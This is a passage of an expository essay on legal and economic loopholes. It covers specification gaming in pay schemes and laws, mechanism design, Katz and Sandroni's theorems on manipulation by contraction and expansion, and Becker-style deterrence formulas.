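# Designing rules and incentives so that exploiting loopholes pays little

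## Rules, gaps and agents who calculate

A loophole is a way to satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Loopholes exist because people write rules in advance, in limited words, and can't foresee everything that others might do. Economists and legal theorists study who looks for loopholes, when exploiting them is worthwhile, and how rule writers can make it less so. They draw mostly on tax codes, pollution limits, loan agreements and pay schemes, though much smaller cases have the same structure.

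*Loopholes*, by the economists Jehiel and Newman (2009), opens with two examples. A California law required motorcyclists to "wear helmets" on public roads, and riders soon complied by strapping the helmets to their arms. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric put counters on its typewriters and paid its typists by the keystroke. One typist began to earn far more than the others because she was eating lunch at her desk with one hand and using the other to hit the most convenient key as fast as she could.

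Each of these rules has a letter, which is what its words require, and a purpose, which is what its designer wanted. The designer may be a legislature, regulator, lender or employer (economists often say "principal"). The agent is whoever is subject to the rule and chooses how to respond. An exploit is a course of action that uses a loophole. Lincoln Electric wanted typed pages but counted keystrokes as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer cares about. Counting keystrokes left the loophole, and tapping one key over lunch was the exploit.

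A patch is a change to a rule that closes a known loophole. The letter of section 27803 of the California Vehicle Code requires riders to wear a safety helmet. A patch now defines wearing as having the helmet "on the person's head" with the straps fastened. The section also states its purpose: the legislature intended to give riders an additional safety benefit.

According to Jehiel and Newman, California rewrote the law in response to the arm-strapping, but they cite no source for the episode, and other evidence makes it doubtful. The state's universal helmet law took effect on January 1, 1992. Justice Sonenshine (1993) quoted the definition, with the word "head" already in it, in *Buhl v. Hannigan*, a state appeal court ruling on the law. Kraus, Peek and Williams (1995), in *Compliance with the 1992 California motorcycle helmet use law*, observed riders at 60 places in seven counties and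 found that helmet use rose from about half in 1991 to more than 99 percent throughout 1992. If riders did carry helmets on their arms, few of them can have done so for long after the law began. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often people use loopholes, though it still illustrates well what a loophole is.

Jehiel and Newman's third case is harder to classify. Division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz received bonuses only when earnings rose from the previous year, so they manipulated the timing of shipments, recorded expenses in the wrong period and falsified dates on sales invoices. This conduct is of two kinds, though Jehiel and Newman treat all of it as loophole use. Shipping an order a week early is avoidance, because the manager stays within the wording of the bonus scheme but defeats its purpose. A manager who writes a false date on an invoice breaks a rule and hides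 the breach, which is evasion. Both differ from ordinary planning, which follows the wording and the purpose of a rule, as when a saver puts money into a pension account because the legislature gave such accounts a tax advantage to encourage their use.

The line between evasion and avoidance matters because penalties apply to breaches and, as Jehiel and Newman point out, punishment cannot deter an agent who has violated nothing. But where the line falls depends on who interprets the rule. Sonenshine held that courts must construe a statute reasonably and practically, in line with the legislature's probable intent. A judge following that approach might well have ruled, even without the patch, that nobody "wears" a helmet on an elbow, in which case the people who strapped helmets to their arms would have been evading the rule from the start.

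### Agents who calculate

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, argued in 1897 that anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else should look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the material consequences that legal knowledge lets him predict. Holmes wanted to separate law from morals. In the 1980s the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz introduced a similar figure to the study of business regulation, the "amoral calculator", a firm that breaks a rule when the profit it expects exceeds the penalty it expects. A calculating agent complies only when complying serves it at least as well as the alternatives.

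Plenty of people do not calculate in this way. Besides the calculating firm, Kagan and Scholz describe firms that break rules they consider unreasonable and firms that break them through bad management. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) allows that some ethical or law-abiding people never consider an illegal move. Some riders complied with the helmet law willingly and others grudgingly. Reporting on the law's first day, Daunt and Ciaffardini (1992) found a recreational rider who had always worn a helmet on the freeway because it protected him. Just before the law took effect, the Los Angeles Times article *Motorcycle Helmet Law Violators to Get Ticket or Warning* quoted an opponent who planned to wear a helmet and go on complaining.

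A 1991 review by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that 42 to 59 percent of motorcycle riders generally wore helmets where the law did not require it or covered only some riders, compared with 92 to 100 percent where the law covered all riders. About half of riders, then, did what the designer wanted with little or no compulsion. This is limited evidence of public spirit, because a selfish rider might also wear a helmet for protection. It does show that a rule has to change less behavior where its purpose already matches the agent's own interest.

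Designers still have reason to plan for the calculating agent. A rule that gives such an agent no reason to cheat will usually hold for more scrupulous people too, and a single calculating agent can find an exploit that others then copy. But not everyone calculates this way, and a designer who assumes they do will add safeguards against exploits that nobody was attempting.

### Choosing the game

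Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies what rules would produce a good result when agents are self-interested. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, calls it the "engineering" side of economic theory. A mechanism designer starts with a desired outcome and works backwards to an institution that would produce it, whereas most economists try to explain or predict the outcomes of existing institutions. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, describes the problem formally. The principal chooses the rules of a game, the agents choose their strategies, and the principal's success depends on the equilibrium they reach.

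This is hard because the designer usually lacks information that the agents have, and the agents do not share the designer's goal. *Introduction to mechanism design and implementation* (Maskin, 2019) illustrates both problems with a cake. A parent wants to divide it so that Alice and Bob each believe they got at least half, but the parent does not know how the children value the cake, and each child simply wants as much as possible. The solution, which is thousands of years old, is for Bob to cut and Alice to choose. Bob expects Alice to take the bigger piece, so he cuts two pieces that he considers equal, and Alice takes the one she prefers. Both then believe they got at least half, and neither has to care about fairness for this to work.

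A rule with this property is incentive compatible: agents who pursue their own interests end up doing what the designer's plan needs them to do. Novikov traces the idea to papers that Leonid Hurwicz published in 1972 and 1973. For rules that ask agents to report something about themselves there is an exact version. Write U(r, t) for what an agent gets by reporting r when the truth is t. The rule is incentive compatible, in the strictest sense, if

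U(t, t) ≥ U(r, t) for every possible report r, whatever the other agents report.

The economist William Vickrey's auction meets this condition. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In Maskin's example, a radio licence is worth $10 million to a company, and the best rival bid is $8 million. If the company bids its true value of $10 million, it wins, pays $8 million and makes a profit of $2 million. A bid of $9 million would win at the same price, so bidding slightly less saves nothing, and a bid of $7 million would lose the licence. If the rival had bid $11 million, the company could have won by bidding $12 million, but it would have lost $1 million on the purchase. A bidder never does better by lying than by bidding honestly, so the auctioneer doesn't need to penalise lying.

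All of this holds only for the moves the designer had in mind. If Bob licks one half of the cake before Alice chooses, which no rule forbids, the division is no longer guaranteed to be fair. Hurwicz distinguished the game the designer wants people to play from the "true game", which contains every feasible move, legal and illegal. Some economists had argued that rules enforce themselves at a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only his own move. Hurwicz answered that this argument covers only legal moves, and that a player with no better legal move may still gain from an illegal one.

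Hurwicz then defined two kinds of success. Enforcement succeeds when illegal strategies are less attractive than legal ones. A strong version would require that, for every illegal move, each player have a legal move that is better whatever the others do. Hurwicz thought this too strict, because a normally law-abiding player may lose out by staying honest when everyone else cheats. Implementation succeeds when the game ends in the outcomes that the legislation envisaged. Loopholes allow enforcement to succeed without implementation. If the law requires riders only to "wear a helmet", and "wear" covers wearing it on an arm, enforcement can be perfect, with every rider complying, while implementation fails completely.

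### When an exploit pays

Hurwicz's comparison between moves becomes usable once it is broken into parts. For a calculating agent, an exploit pays if

G − S − K − pF > 0.

G is how much more the agent gains from the exploit than from complying in the ordinary way. S is the cost of finding the exploit, and K is the cost of carrying it out. The last term is the expected penalty, where p is the probability that someone catches the agent and holds him liable, and F is the penalty. The formula treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,500 as equal to a certain loss of $150, but a cautious agent would consider the risk worse.

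The same formula covers evasion and avoidance, which differ mostly in p, the probability of a penalty. The law firm Shouse Law puts the California fine for riding without a helmet at $197. If police ticket one such ride in fifty, the expected penalty is $3.94 a ride. For a rider who complies with the wording of the law, p is close to zero, so raising the fine to $10,000 would not affect him.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the typist taps five times a second for half an hour each lunch, or 9,000 keystrokes. At ten cents per thousand, she earns 90 cents a lunch, or $225 over 250 working days. She values the effort of working out the trick at $5 and the lost rest at 30 cents a day, or $75 over the year. The company has not banned idle tapping, so her expected penalty is zero. Her net gain is 225 − 5 − 75 − 0, or $145. Each remedy open to the company changes one or more of these terms.

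| What the company does | What changes | Net gain over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | $145 |
| Halves the keystroke rate and adds a fixed wage | G falls to $112.50 | $32.50 |
| Keeps the pay formula secret, so the trick is harder to work out | S rises to $100 | $50 |
| Locks the typing room at lunch, so she must come in early to tap | K rises to $240 | −$20 |
| Bans idle tapping, catches one offender in ten a year and fines her $1,500 | pF rises to $150 | −$5 |
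| Notices the trick and fixes the scheme within five days | G falls to $4.50, K to $1.50 | −$2 |

Partial remedies may leave the exploit profitable. If a company pays by the keystroke, for example, halving the rate still rewards employees for needless tapping. Banning the conduct also makes it punishable. Until the company bans it, the probability of a fine, p, is zero, however large the fine, F, would be. Even with a ban, large penalties have limits.

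Unlike the other costs, the search cost S comes before the agent knows whether there is anything to find. If her chance of finding an exploit is q, searching is worthwhile when q(G − K − pF) > S. With the typist's original figures that means q × 150 > 5, so she breaks even with a one-in-thirty chance. Once she has found the trick, S no longer affects her decision, and a colleague who watches her do it has almost no search cost. The five-day repair therefore deters only the discoverer. Tapping earns her 60 cents a day after subtracting the lost rest, so she needs more than eight working days to recover her $5, whereas a colleague who copies her makes a profit from the first lunch.

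### Harm and burden

Net gain measures what the agent gets out of an exploit, but the designer also has to weigh the harm the exploit does, the cost of running a remedy, and the burden the remedy puts on people who would never have cheated. A remedy is worth having when the harm it prevents exceeds its cost and burden combined. If one typist in forty taps through lunch, the company loses $225 a year, and hiring a supervisor for $1,500 to stop her would be foolish. If all forty do it, the loss is $9,000 and the supervisor is cheap by comparison. Real remedies can be expensive or burdensome. Jehiel and Newman report that Lincoln Electric replaced the piece rate with fixed wages and close supervision, which also took the reward for speed away from every honest typist. Heinz introduced costly accounting and supervisory procedures and changed its reporting structure.

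Counting loopholes is therefore a bad way to judge a rule. The famous gap in the California law, the helmet on the arm, seems to have mattered very little, while poor helmets mattered more. Kraus and colleagues found that 7 percent of riders used nonstandard helmets after the law took effect. Peek-Asa, McArthur and Kraus, in *The prevalence of non-standard helmet use and head injuries among motorcycle riders*, put the average at 10.2 percent, with a range from zero to 48 percent across observation sites. Riders in nonstandard helmets had more frequent and more severe head injuries than riders in standard helmets or no helmet at all. Part of that difference may reflect who buys such helmets and how they ride, but the finding gives no sign that the helmets protected anyone.

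Some of these riders were breaking the law. Others may have been obeying it, since Sonenshine read the statute as requiring only that the consumer wear a helmet bearing a certification of compliance. On that reading, a rider can comply by wearing a flimsy helmet that has the right label but doesn't protect the head.

Despite its gaps, the law seems to have achieved most of its purpose. The Los Angeles Times reported in *37.5% Decline in Deaths Credited to Helmet Law* that fatalities fell from 70.1 to 51.5 per 100,000 motorcycles between 1991 and 1992, a drop of about a quarter. Before-and-after figures from one state cannot rule out other causes, but the GAO had already reviewed twenty studies comparing fatality rates with and without universal helmet laws, and they consistently found lower rates under the laws.

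The helmet law burdened people who weren't trying to get around it. One of the riders who sued in *Buhl v. Hannigan* needed a hearing aid to hear traffic, but it produced feedback inside a helmet. Another was a Sikh who wore a turban. Sonenshine rejected their claims, holding that the legislature could have created exemptions and still could, and that weighing benefits against burdens was the legislature's job. The California Attorney General later concluded that the law also had no exemption for a man whose job in the motorcycle industry required him to ride and whose medical condition made wearing a helmet hazardous. Exemptions would help all three men, but every other rider could then try to meet the wording of an exemption, and it is easy to complain about a hearing aid.

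## Whether a rule system can be free of loopholes

Lawyers usually explain loopholes as a poor fit between a rule's words and its purpose. A rule is underinclusive when its words miss conduct the designer wanted to stop, and overinclusive when they catch conduct the designer would have left alone. The rule "Wear helmets" was underinclusive because it didn't say to wear them on the head. If poor fit explained every loophole, all loopholes would be drafting errors, and a designer with unlimited time and foresight could write rules without any.

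Leo Katz, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010) that most loopholes arise because the law tries to serve several principles at once, not because its wording covers too many or too few cases. In his view, better drafting would not remove these loopholes, which lawyers exploit much as a shrewd parliamentarian exploits the order of votes.

Katz defended this claim in *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, with examples of people getting around rules that nobody drafted badly. Some religions forbid lending at interest, so a borrower sells the lender an object and agrees to buy it back later at a higher price. Believers who do this don't think God worded the commandment carelessly. In the early 1980s, Poles protested against the suppression of the trade union Solidarity by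 strolling along the main promenade during the official news broadcast with their hats on backwards, even though a dictatorship doesn't need a precisely worded rule to punish people. Katz also finds it easier to mislead someone than to lie outright, although no legislature wrote the rule against lying.

These cases do not refute the drafting explanation. The sale and repurchase follows the wording of the ban on interest but defeats its purpose, no matter who wrote the ban. The Polish government's problem was enforcement, since it would have had to punish crowds of people for taking a walk. Katz's own theory of where loopholes come from is more interesting than his objections to the drafting explanation.

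### Borrowing from the theory of voting

*Legal Loopholes and Voting Paradoxes* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) retells the law school story that the theory starts from. Some professors marked their exams late, and colleagues proposed fining them €100 a day. About two thirds of the faculty supported the fine. The worst procrastinator asked around before the meeting and found three factions of equal size.

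| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radicals | €1,000 | €100 | No fine |
| Moderates | €100 | No fine | €1,000 |
| Conservatives | No fine | €1,000 | €100 |

In a straight vote, a €100 fine would have beaten no fine with the support of Radicals and Moderates. But the procrastinator proposed an amendment to raise the fine to €1,000, and Radicals and Conservatives voted for it. The faculty then had to choose between €1,000 and no fine, and Moderates and Conservatives voted for no fine. He avoided the fine by adding an option that he did not want and that had no chance of winning the final vote.

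Each faction's ranking is consistent, but the majority prefers €100 to nothing, €1,000 to €100, and nothing to €1,000. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. *Public Choice and Law's Either/Or Inclination*, Levmore's review of Katz's later book on the subject, lists Arrow's conditions. A voting method should work for any set of individual rankings, produce a group ranking without cycles, follow the voters when they all agree, give no single voter the power to dictate, and rank two options without regard to a third. With three or more options, no method can guarantee all five.

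Katz applies his voting argument to law by treating legal principles as voters. Self-defence law combines a right to stand one's ground with a principle against disproportionate force. Which of them prevails depends on whether the person under attack can retreat, so anyone who controls whether retreat is possible controls the outcome, as the procrastinator did with his amendment.

The analogy is imperfect. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that principles can carry unequal weights and, unlike voters, do not behave strategically. Huang (2013), another reviewer of the book, complained that Katz never stated precisely how Arrow's theorem connects to loopholes. Katz and the economist Alvaro Sandroni later proved a theorem about law that does not depend on the analogy.

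### Removing options and adding them

*Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* (Katz and Sandroni, 2022) models the law as a function L. If B is the set of options a person has on some occasion, L(B) is the set of those that are legal, and it always contains at least one option. The person never lies, hides anything or chooses an illegal option, but he may be able to change B.

One way to change the set of available options is to remove some of them. Suppose B is a smaller set inside a larger set B\*, and at least one option that was legal in B\* is still available in B. The law is open to manipulation by contraction if some option is illegal when the choice is from B\* but legal when the choice is from B.

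Self-defence works like this. A man under deadly attack can kill his attacker, let himself be killed, or escape. The law allows him to escape or to die, but not to kill:

L({kill, die, escape}) = {die, escape}.

If he has no escape route, the law allows him to kill:

L({kill, die}) = {kill, die}.

If the law allows killing in self-defence when there is no escape, a man who wants his enemy dead can arrange to be attacked by him in a place with no way out. In an example from Philosophical Disquisitions, a man called Samson tracks down three robbers who assaulted his family, confronts them in a park at night, provokes them into attacking him and kills one of them in "self-defence".

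The definition would be trivial if it did not require one legal option to survive. The law always leaves something legal, so removing every legal option would automatically legalise one that had been illegal. Here dying remains available and legal throughout, yet the legal status of killing still changes.

Katz and Sandroni find the same pattern in bankruptcy and asylum. A debtor with savings must pay his debts, but he may refuse if he first moves the savings into a pension that creditors cannot touch. A visitor from a dictatorship has no right to stay in the United States if he could live quietly at home, but he can remove that option by publicly criticising his government while abroad.

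The other manoeuvre is to add an option. The law is open to manipulation by expansion if some option is illegal in a set B but legal in a larger set B\* that contains B. The agent doesn't have to choose the added option, just as the procrastinator didn't want to pay €1,000 a day.

The main example is a dispute over land. An owner sells his land to Ann, who is supposed to record the purchase in a public register but forgets. He then fraudulently sells it to Ben, who knows about Ann and records his purchase. Finally he sells it to Cal, who records his purchase too, without checking the register and without knowing about Ann. Three sensible rules settle the disputes between pairs of buyers:

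- Ann beats Ben, because a buyer who knows of an earlier sale cannot defeat it by recording first.
- Ben beats Cal, because Ben bought and recorded earlier.
- Cal beats Ann, because he recorded, she did not, and he knew nothing of her purchase.

If all three go to court, someone has to win, and whoever wins would have lost to one of the others alone. Suppose the court would choose Ann. She would lose a case against Cal alone, so she brings Ben into the case, or buys his claim, and wins. This is manipulation by expansion. Cal loses the three-way case but wins if Ben drops out, which is manipulation by contraction. If the land is worth $300,000, Ann would pay Ben almost that much to appear, and Cal would pay him almost that much to stay away, even though Ben can't win while Ann is in court.

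The land case does not fit the model perfectly, because the "options" are awards among which a judge chooses, while the buyers do the manoeuvring. But it shows that a single legal system can be open to both manoeuvres at once. Katz and Sandroni call such a system extremely manipulable.

Many real schemes take several steps, and these reduce to contraction and expansion. Huang describes a cartoon from Katz's book in which children queuing for a film may let a friend in ahead of them but not behind them, because letting someone in behind harms the next child without her consent. Amanda lets Suzy in ahead of her, and Suzy immediately lets Amanda in ahead of *her*. Each step is permitted, but Suzy ends up behind Amanda, which the rule was meant to prevent. Katz and Sandroni call this resequencing, and they prove that a legal system allows it exactly when the system is open to contraction, expansion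 or both.

### Ranking everything on one scale

Katz and Sandroni's main theorem gives the condition for escaping both manoeuvres. A legal system is non-manipulable if and only if it ranks all possible options on one scale and, on each occasion, makes the highest-ranked available options legal and the rest illegal. In symbols, there must be a number u(x) for every option x such that

x is in L(B) exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in B.

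(Their formal definition of a non-manipulable law prints "expansion" twice, where one of the two should be "contraction".)

A scale blocks both manoeuvres because an option is illegal only if some available option outranks it. Adding options leaves that better option in place, so the illegal one stays illegal. Removing options doesn't help either as long as one of the top-ranked options remains, because it still outranks the illegal one. The converse, that only a scale can block both, comes from a 1971 result by the economist Amartya Sen about consistent choice.

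Katz and Sandroni (2016), in *The Inevitability and Ubiquity of Cycling in All Feasible Legal Regimes*, argue that a reasonable legal system could not use such a scale. Their example concerns duress, the defence available to someone who commits a crime under a sufficiently serious threat. A writer might help to rob a bank, suffer severe burns, or lose a manuscript he has worked on for years. They consider his choice between each pair of these outcomes.

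| The writer's choice | What the law allows | What a scale would require |
|---|---|---|
| Burns or loss of the manuscript | Either | Burns and loss rank equally |
| Robbery or burns | Either | Robbery and burns rank equally |
| Robbery or loss of the manuscript | Only loss of the manuscript | Loss ranks above robbery |

The first two rows make all three options equal, and the last contradicts them. No scale can produce this law.

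Each row rests on a premise that a critic might want to reject. The first assumes a minimal autonomy, meaning that the law should leave a choice to the writer when it affects only him. Without that premise, the law might forbid him to run into his burning house and rescue the manuscript if he would be burned doing so. The second row is the duress defence itself, and a legal system without it would punish him for refusing to be burned. The third relies on what Katz and Sandroni call responsiveness, meaning that the law should consider how much a person stands to lose before it excuses harm to others. If losing a manuscript excused bank robbery, lesser losses would soon have to excuse it too.

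They also make a general argument. Suppose the law lets someone choose freely between two private benefits, one worth a million dollars to him and the other one dollar. If the law ranks options on a single scale, it must rank these two as equal. Now suppose that enjoying either benefit would put a stranger at risk. A law that ranks options this way must allow the risk for one dollar if it allows it for a million.

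Levmore suggests that a single decision-maker, unlike a group of voters, could stay consistent by assigning points. In the writer's case, suppose a legislature scores burns at −60, robbery at −50 and a lost manuscript at −30. These scores are consistent, and nobody can manipulate the resulting law by adding or removing options. But a writer who accepts burns to save his manuscript now breaks the law, because −60 is worse than −30. And when gangsters threaten to burn him, the law requires him to help them rob the bank, rather than just allowing it. Points work only if the law stops letting people choose for themselves, except where two options tie.

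The argument for this part of the theory is strong because three options and three ordinary legal judgements are enough to rule out a scale, and each alternative looks worse than the loophole.

Katz and Sandroni also argue that combining legal doctrines can make the law manipulable, even when each doctrine is consistent by itself. In one example, three patients arrive at an emergency room that has one doctor. The first is in much worse condition than the second, and the second than the third. The ordinary rule is to treat the worst injury first, but the first and third patients are married and have agreed that the third should go ahead of the first. If the hospital respects their agreement, the first patient comes before the second, the second before the third, and the third before the first.

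The theorem behind this example assumes at least three options and two doctrines. It applies to any method of combining doctrines that follows the applicable doctrines whenever they all agree on a case. For every such method, some set of consistent doctrines will combine into a law that is open to both contraction and expansion. The theorem does not show that every pair of doctrines clashes.

### Chasing the manoeuvre backwards

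Legislatures and courts do respond to such schemes. They undo transfers a debtor made just before bankruptcy, and some deny a defence to a person who deliberately created the emergency he relies on. American law forbids people to split a cash transaction into small amounts to avoid reporting it. Katz and Sandroni call these anti-evasion rules, although most of the schemes the rules target are avoidance rather than evasion.

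An anti-evasion rule aimed at the man who blocks his own escape could keep the killing illegal if he could have escaped earlier. He can respond by choosing in advance to meet his enemy in a place that never had an exit. The law can cover that choice too, but then he has a reason to prepare even earlier. Katz and Sandroni observe that debtors already do this by paying their favoured creditors long enough before bankruptcy to avoid the rule on transfers.

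To test whether a law could prevent evasion by looking back indefinitely at an agent's earlier choices, Katz and Sandroni add a stage to the model in which he first chooses which set of options he will face later. They say that a law cannot be evaded if no option is illegal in one of these sets and legal in another. They then prove that only a "strict" law meets this test, meaning one under which each act is always legal or always illegal, whatever the alternatives were and however they came about. Killing, for example, would have to be legal in every situation or in none.

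They illustrate the cost of a law that nobody can evade with a robber who threatens to reveal embarrassing secrets unless his victim opens a safe. She may not kill him over that threat. She destroys the key instead, and the enraged robber tries to do her serious harm. Under such a law, she still may not kill him, however badly he is about to hurt her, because killing him was illegal before she destroyed the key. Self-defence, duress and necessity would all disappear, and so would the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control.

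This proves that anti-evasion rules cannot eliminate manipulation without abolishing defences that almost everybody wants to keep, but the rules may still work well. Suppose a bankruptcy court can undo transfers from the previous two years. A debtor can still protect his savings, but he must foresee his bankruptcy more than two years ahead and tie up the money while he might still need it. Many debtors will not manage that. Extending the rules to cover earlier steps makes an exploit harder to plan and more expensive to carry out, even though there is always a still earlier step that they don't cover.

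Katz and Sandroni accept that such rules can reduce manipulation, but they also object that the rules are hard to justify. They argue that a law without a single ranking has no clear overall goal, so it is hard to say that a manoeuvre defeats it. If the law really favours Ann when all three buyers are in court, it is unclear why she should not bring Ben into the case.

### How much the theorem proves

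A rule system can be non-manipulable in Katz and Sandroni's sense and still have loopholes. A helmet law might count wearing a helmet on the head or on the arm as compliance, and riding without one as a violation. Such a law ranks all its options on one scale, with the two ways of wearing a helmet tied at the top. By the theorem nobody can manipulate it, yet it has the same loophole that made the California law famous. The typist at Lincoln Electric also added or removed no options, but found an activity that her employer's proxy rewarded by mistake. Katz and Sandroni present their account as a complement to the usual one, and these cases fit that view better than Katz's earlier claim that *most* loopholes have nothing to do with wording. A designer has to consider both loopholes that depend on adding or removing options and those that come from a badly worded rule or a flawed proxy.

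The theorem also proves only that loopholes exist. The same is true of the best-known result on dishonest voting, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. If a voting rule allows three or more outcomes and no voter is a dictator, some voter in some situation does better by misreporting his preferences. The Radicals at the law school were in such a situation. They voted honestly for the €1,000 amendment and ended up with no fine, their last choice. If they had pretended to prefer €100, the amendment would have failed and the €100 fine would have passed.

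Vickrey's auction, where bidders do best by bidding honestly, is consistent with the theorem because it deals with a narrower range of preferences, in which each bidder cares only about whether he wins and what he pays. Katz and Sandroni's result differs from Gibbard and Satterthwaite's in that the agent doesn't need to lie and changes his options openly. It also differs from agenda manipulation, where the person in charge of the vote, rather than the people subject to the outcome, does the manipulating.

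Neither theorem shows how often the opportunity arises. Levmore reports that political scientists disagree about whether voting cycles are rare or merely hidden by procedures that limit the choices. He also asks why anything in law is straightforward if competing principles always make the law manipulable. Katz and Sandroni address frequency with examples rather than counts, and they describe several of the examples as highly stylised.

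How much someone gains from a loophole matters at least as much as how often loopholes occur. In the model, the agent can move from one set of options to another without effort or risk, but finding and carrying out an exploit can require enormous effort or risk. Samson could have died in the park. A visitor who denounces his government can no longer count on going home safely, and if the United States rejects his asylum claim, it may send him back to people who now want to punish him.

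A designer can also reduce what an exploit is worth without closing the loophole. Suppose a debtor has $100,000 in savings and owes more than that. He can put the money into a house that creditors cannot seize, and fees take 6 percent. If the law sets no limit on the exemption, he keeps $94,000 that would otherwise have gone to his creditors. If it protects only the first $20,000 he puts into the house, he keeps $18,800. Both laws are open to manipulation by contraction, and the theorem does not distinguish between them, but the exploit is worth five times as much under the first. *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, a UCLA Law Review article, similarly argues that leaving evasion alone is a mistake when much of an activity happens at the margin of a rule and more of it is moving there.

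Not every change in a person's options is an abuse of the rules. If an attacker locks the door, his victim can no longer escape and may legally kill him, but the victim has manipulated nothing. The law of self-defence depends on the available options because it is meant to permit killing when a person has no safer way to survive. Even deliberate manoeuvres can be hard to classify. A visitor who denounces his government may have done it to get a visa, but he would now face persecution at home, and asylum exists to protect people from that.

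Describing the options more finely doesn't close the loophole. If "killing when escape is possible" and "killing when it is not" are different acts, then no single act changes from illegal to legal, and the inconsistency disappears. Katz and Sandroni object that this method would remove every inconsistency, including real ones. It also doesn't help a designer, because a man who wants his enemy dead doesn't care which description applies and still gains by arranging for the legal one.

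Their claim that a law without a single scale lacks a clear purpose is less convincing. Huang repeats an example of Sen's in which a guest politely follows a rule of never taking the largest slice of cake. Offered a small and a medium slice, she takes the small one, but when the host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one. The extra slice makes the medium one acceptable, as in manipulation by expansion, yet her rule is simple and its purpose is obvious.

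Katz nevertheless draws a moral conclusion from the lack of a clear ranking. In *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, he argues that a lawyer who exploits a loophole need feel no worse than a parliamentarian who defeats a bill with a cunning amendment, because when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no outcome is what the legislature truly wants. Huang replies that loopholes may be unavoidable, but a lawyer still chooses to use a particular one for a particular client and is responsible for that choice.

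Katz's later work gives another reason for doubt. *The Law-Decision Game* (Feddersen, Katz and Sandroni, 2024) studies a law-maker who has one clear ranking of outcomes but only limited penalties. For example, a mother would like her teenage son not to drink, but would rather he drink at home than drink and drive. His preferences are the reverse. Suppose not drinking is worth 0 to him, drinking at home 4, and drinking and driving 8, and her only punishment takes away 5. If he has no car, she should punish drinking at home, since 4 − 5 is less than 0 and he will stay sober. If he has a car and she punishes both, he gets 4 − 5 = −1 from drinking at home and 8 − 5 = 3 from drinking and driving, so he drives. If she punishes only drinking and driving, he gets 4 at home and 3 on the road, so he drinks at home.

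The mother's best rule therefore lets her son drink at home exactly when he could drive. No single scale of legal and illegal acts can reproduce this rule, although her own ranking never changes. Feddersen and his co-authors prove that, in their model, an outside observer can infer the law-maker's preferences from the law and people's choices only when those choices form a cycle, as the son's do. If he borrows a car just so that his mother will let him drink at home, he has defeated her purpose, and she would have good reason to forbid it.

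## What penalties can and cannot deter

The mother whose son had a car could not stop him from drinking and driving, because he valued it at 8 and avoiding her only punishment at 5. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) studied the same problem when enforcers miss many offences, a complication the mother did not face. His article launched the economic analysis of law enforcement, and he meant it to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as murder and robbery.

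If finding and carrying out an offence cost nothing, the earlier formula for the net gain shrinks to G − pF. Becker's condition follows: a calculating agent complies when

pF ≥ G.

If the gain is $100 and the enforcer catches one offender in ten, the fine must be at least $1,000. If the law caps fines at $400, the enforcer has to catch one in four.

Becker noticed that raising p, the chance of conviction, takes more police, judges and juries, while raising F, the fine, mostly moves money from one person to another. Halving p and doubling F leaves the expected penalty unchanged and saves on enforcement, so if offenders care only about the average penalty, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. Such a policy would deter offenders more if they dislike risk and less if they enjoy it. Becker thought that many enjoy it, because early estimates for seven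 serious crimes found that the chance of conviction usually mattered more than the severity of the punishment.

Governments rarely follow the cheap policy. According to *Pigou, Becker and the Regulation of Punishment-Proof Firms* (Davidson, Martin and Wilson, 2012), economists call this the "Becker conundrum", and many of the more than 200 articles published on enforcement since 1968 try to resolve it.

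### When a court may find no breach

With an open breach, p mostly depends on whether anyone notices. With an exploit, a court must also agree that the agent did something wrong. Suppose a tax scheme saves its user $100. The tax authority audits half the users, and 30 percent of those it audits end up liable. A user who loses repays the $100 and pays a 20 percent penalty. The expected cost is

0.5 × 0.3 × $120 = $18,

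so the scheme is still worth $82 on average. To deter it, the total sanction would have to be $100 ÷ 0.15, or about $667. That means a penalty of $567 on top of repayment, 28 times the existing one.

If the same taxpayer hid income instead, and every audit led to liability, a penalty of $100 on top of repayment would be enough. Auditing every user of the scheme would raise the expected cost only to $36, because most users would still win. A clearer rule could do more. If it raised the chance of liability after an audit from 30 to 90 percent, the necessary penalty would fall from $567 to $122.

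Repayment alone is a weak deterrent because a person who just has to return what he gained loses only what he spent on the attempt.

### Why the designer cannot keep raising F

A fine cannot take more than the offender has. If a firm has $400, a fine of $1,000 deters it no more than a fine of $400. Davidson, Martin and Wilson add that ruinous fines also affect firms that obey the law. In their model, firms borrow money, some of them evade a regulation, and the government collects its fines before lenders are repaid. If an evader is caught and the fine bankrupts it, it does not pay the interest on the last dollar it borrowed. Extra borrowing therefore costs it only 6 percent on average when the interest rate is 8 percent and one firm in four is inspected, so it borrows too much. Lenders cannot tell evaders from honest firms, so they charge everyone more. In the model, modest fines with frequent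 inspection are best where inspection is cheap, but bankrupting fines can be better where it is expensive.

Courts and voters expect a punishment to be in proportion to the offence. In *Insincere Rules*, Gilbert (2015) mentions a New York street vendor fined $2,250 because his table was an inch too tall and two inches too close to a shop entrance. Fines like that create political pressure to lower them. They may also make convictions rarer because, as Becker acknowledged, judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. If tripling a $400 fine cut the conviction rate from 25 to 6 percent, the expected penalty would fall from $100 to $72.

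Then there are mistakes. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, pointed out that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it makes innocence less valuable. Let w be the probability that a person who complies gets the penalty anyway. Complying then costs him wF on average, and Becker's condition becomes

(p − w)F ≥ G.

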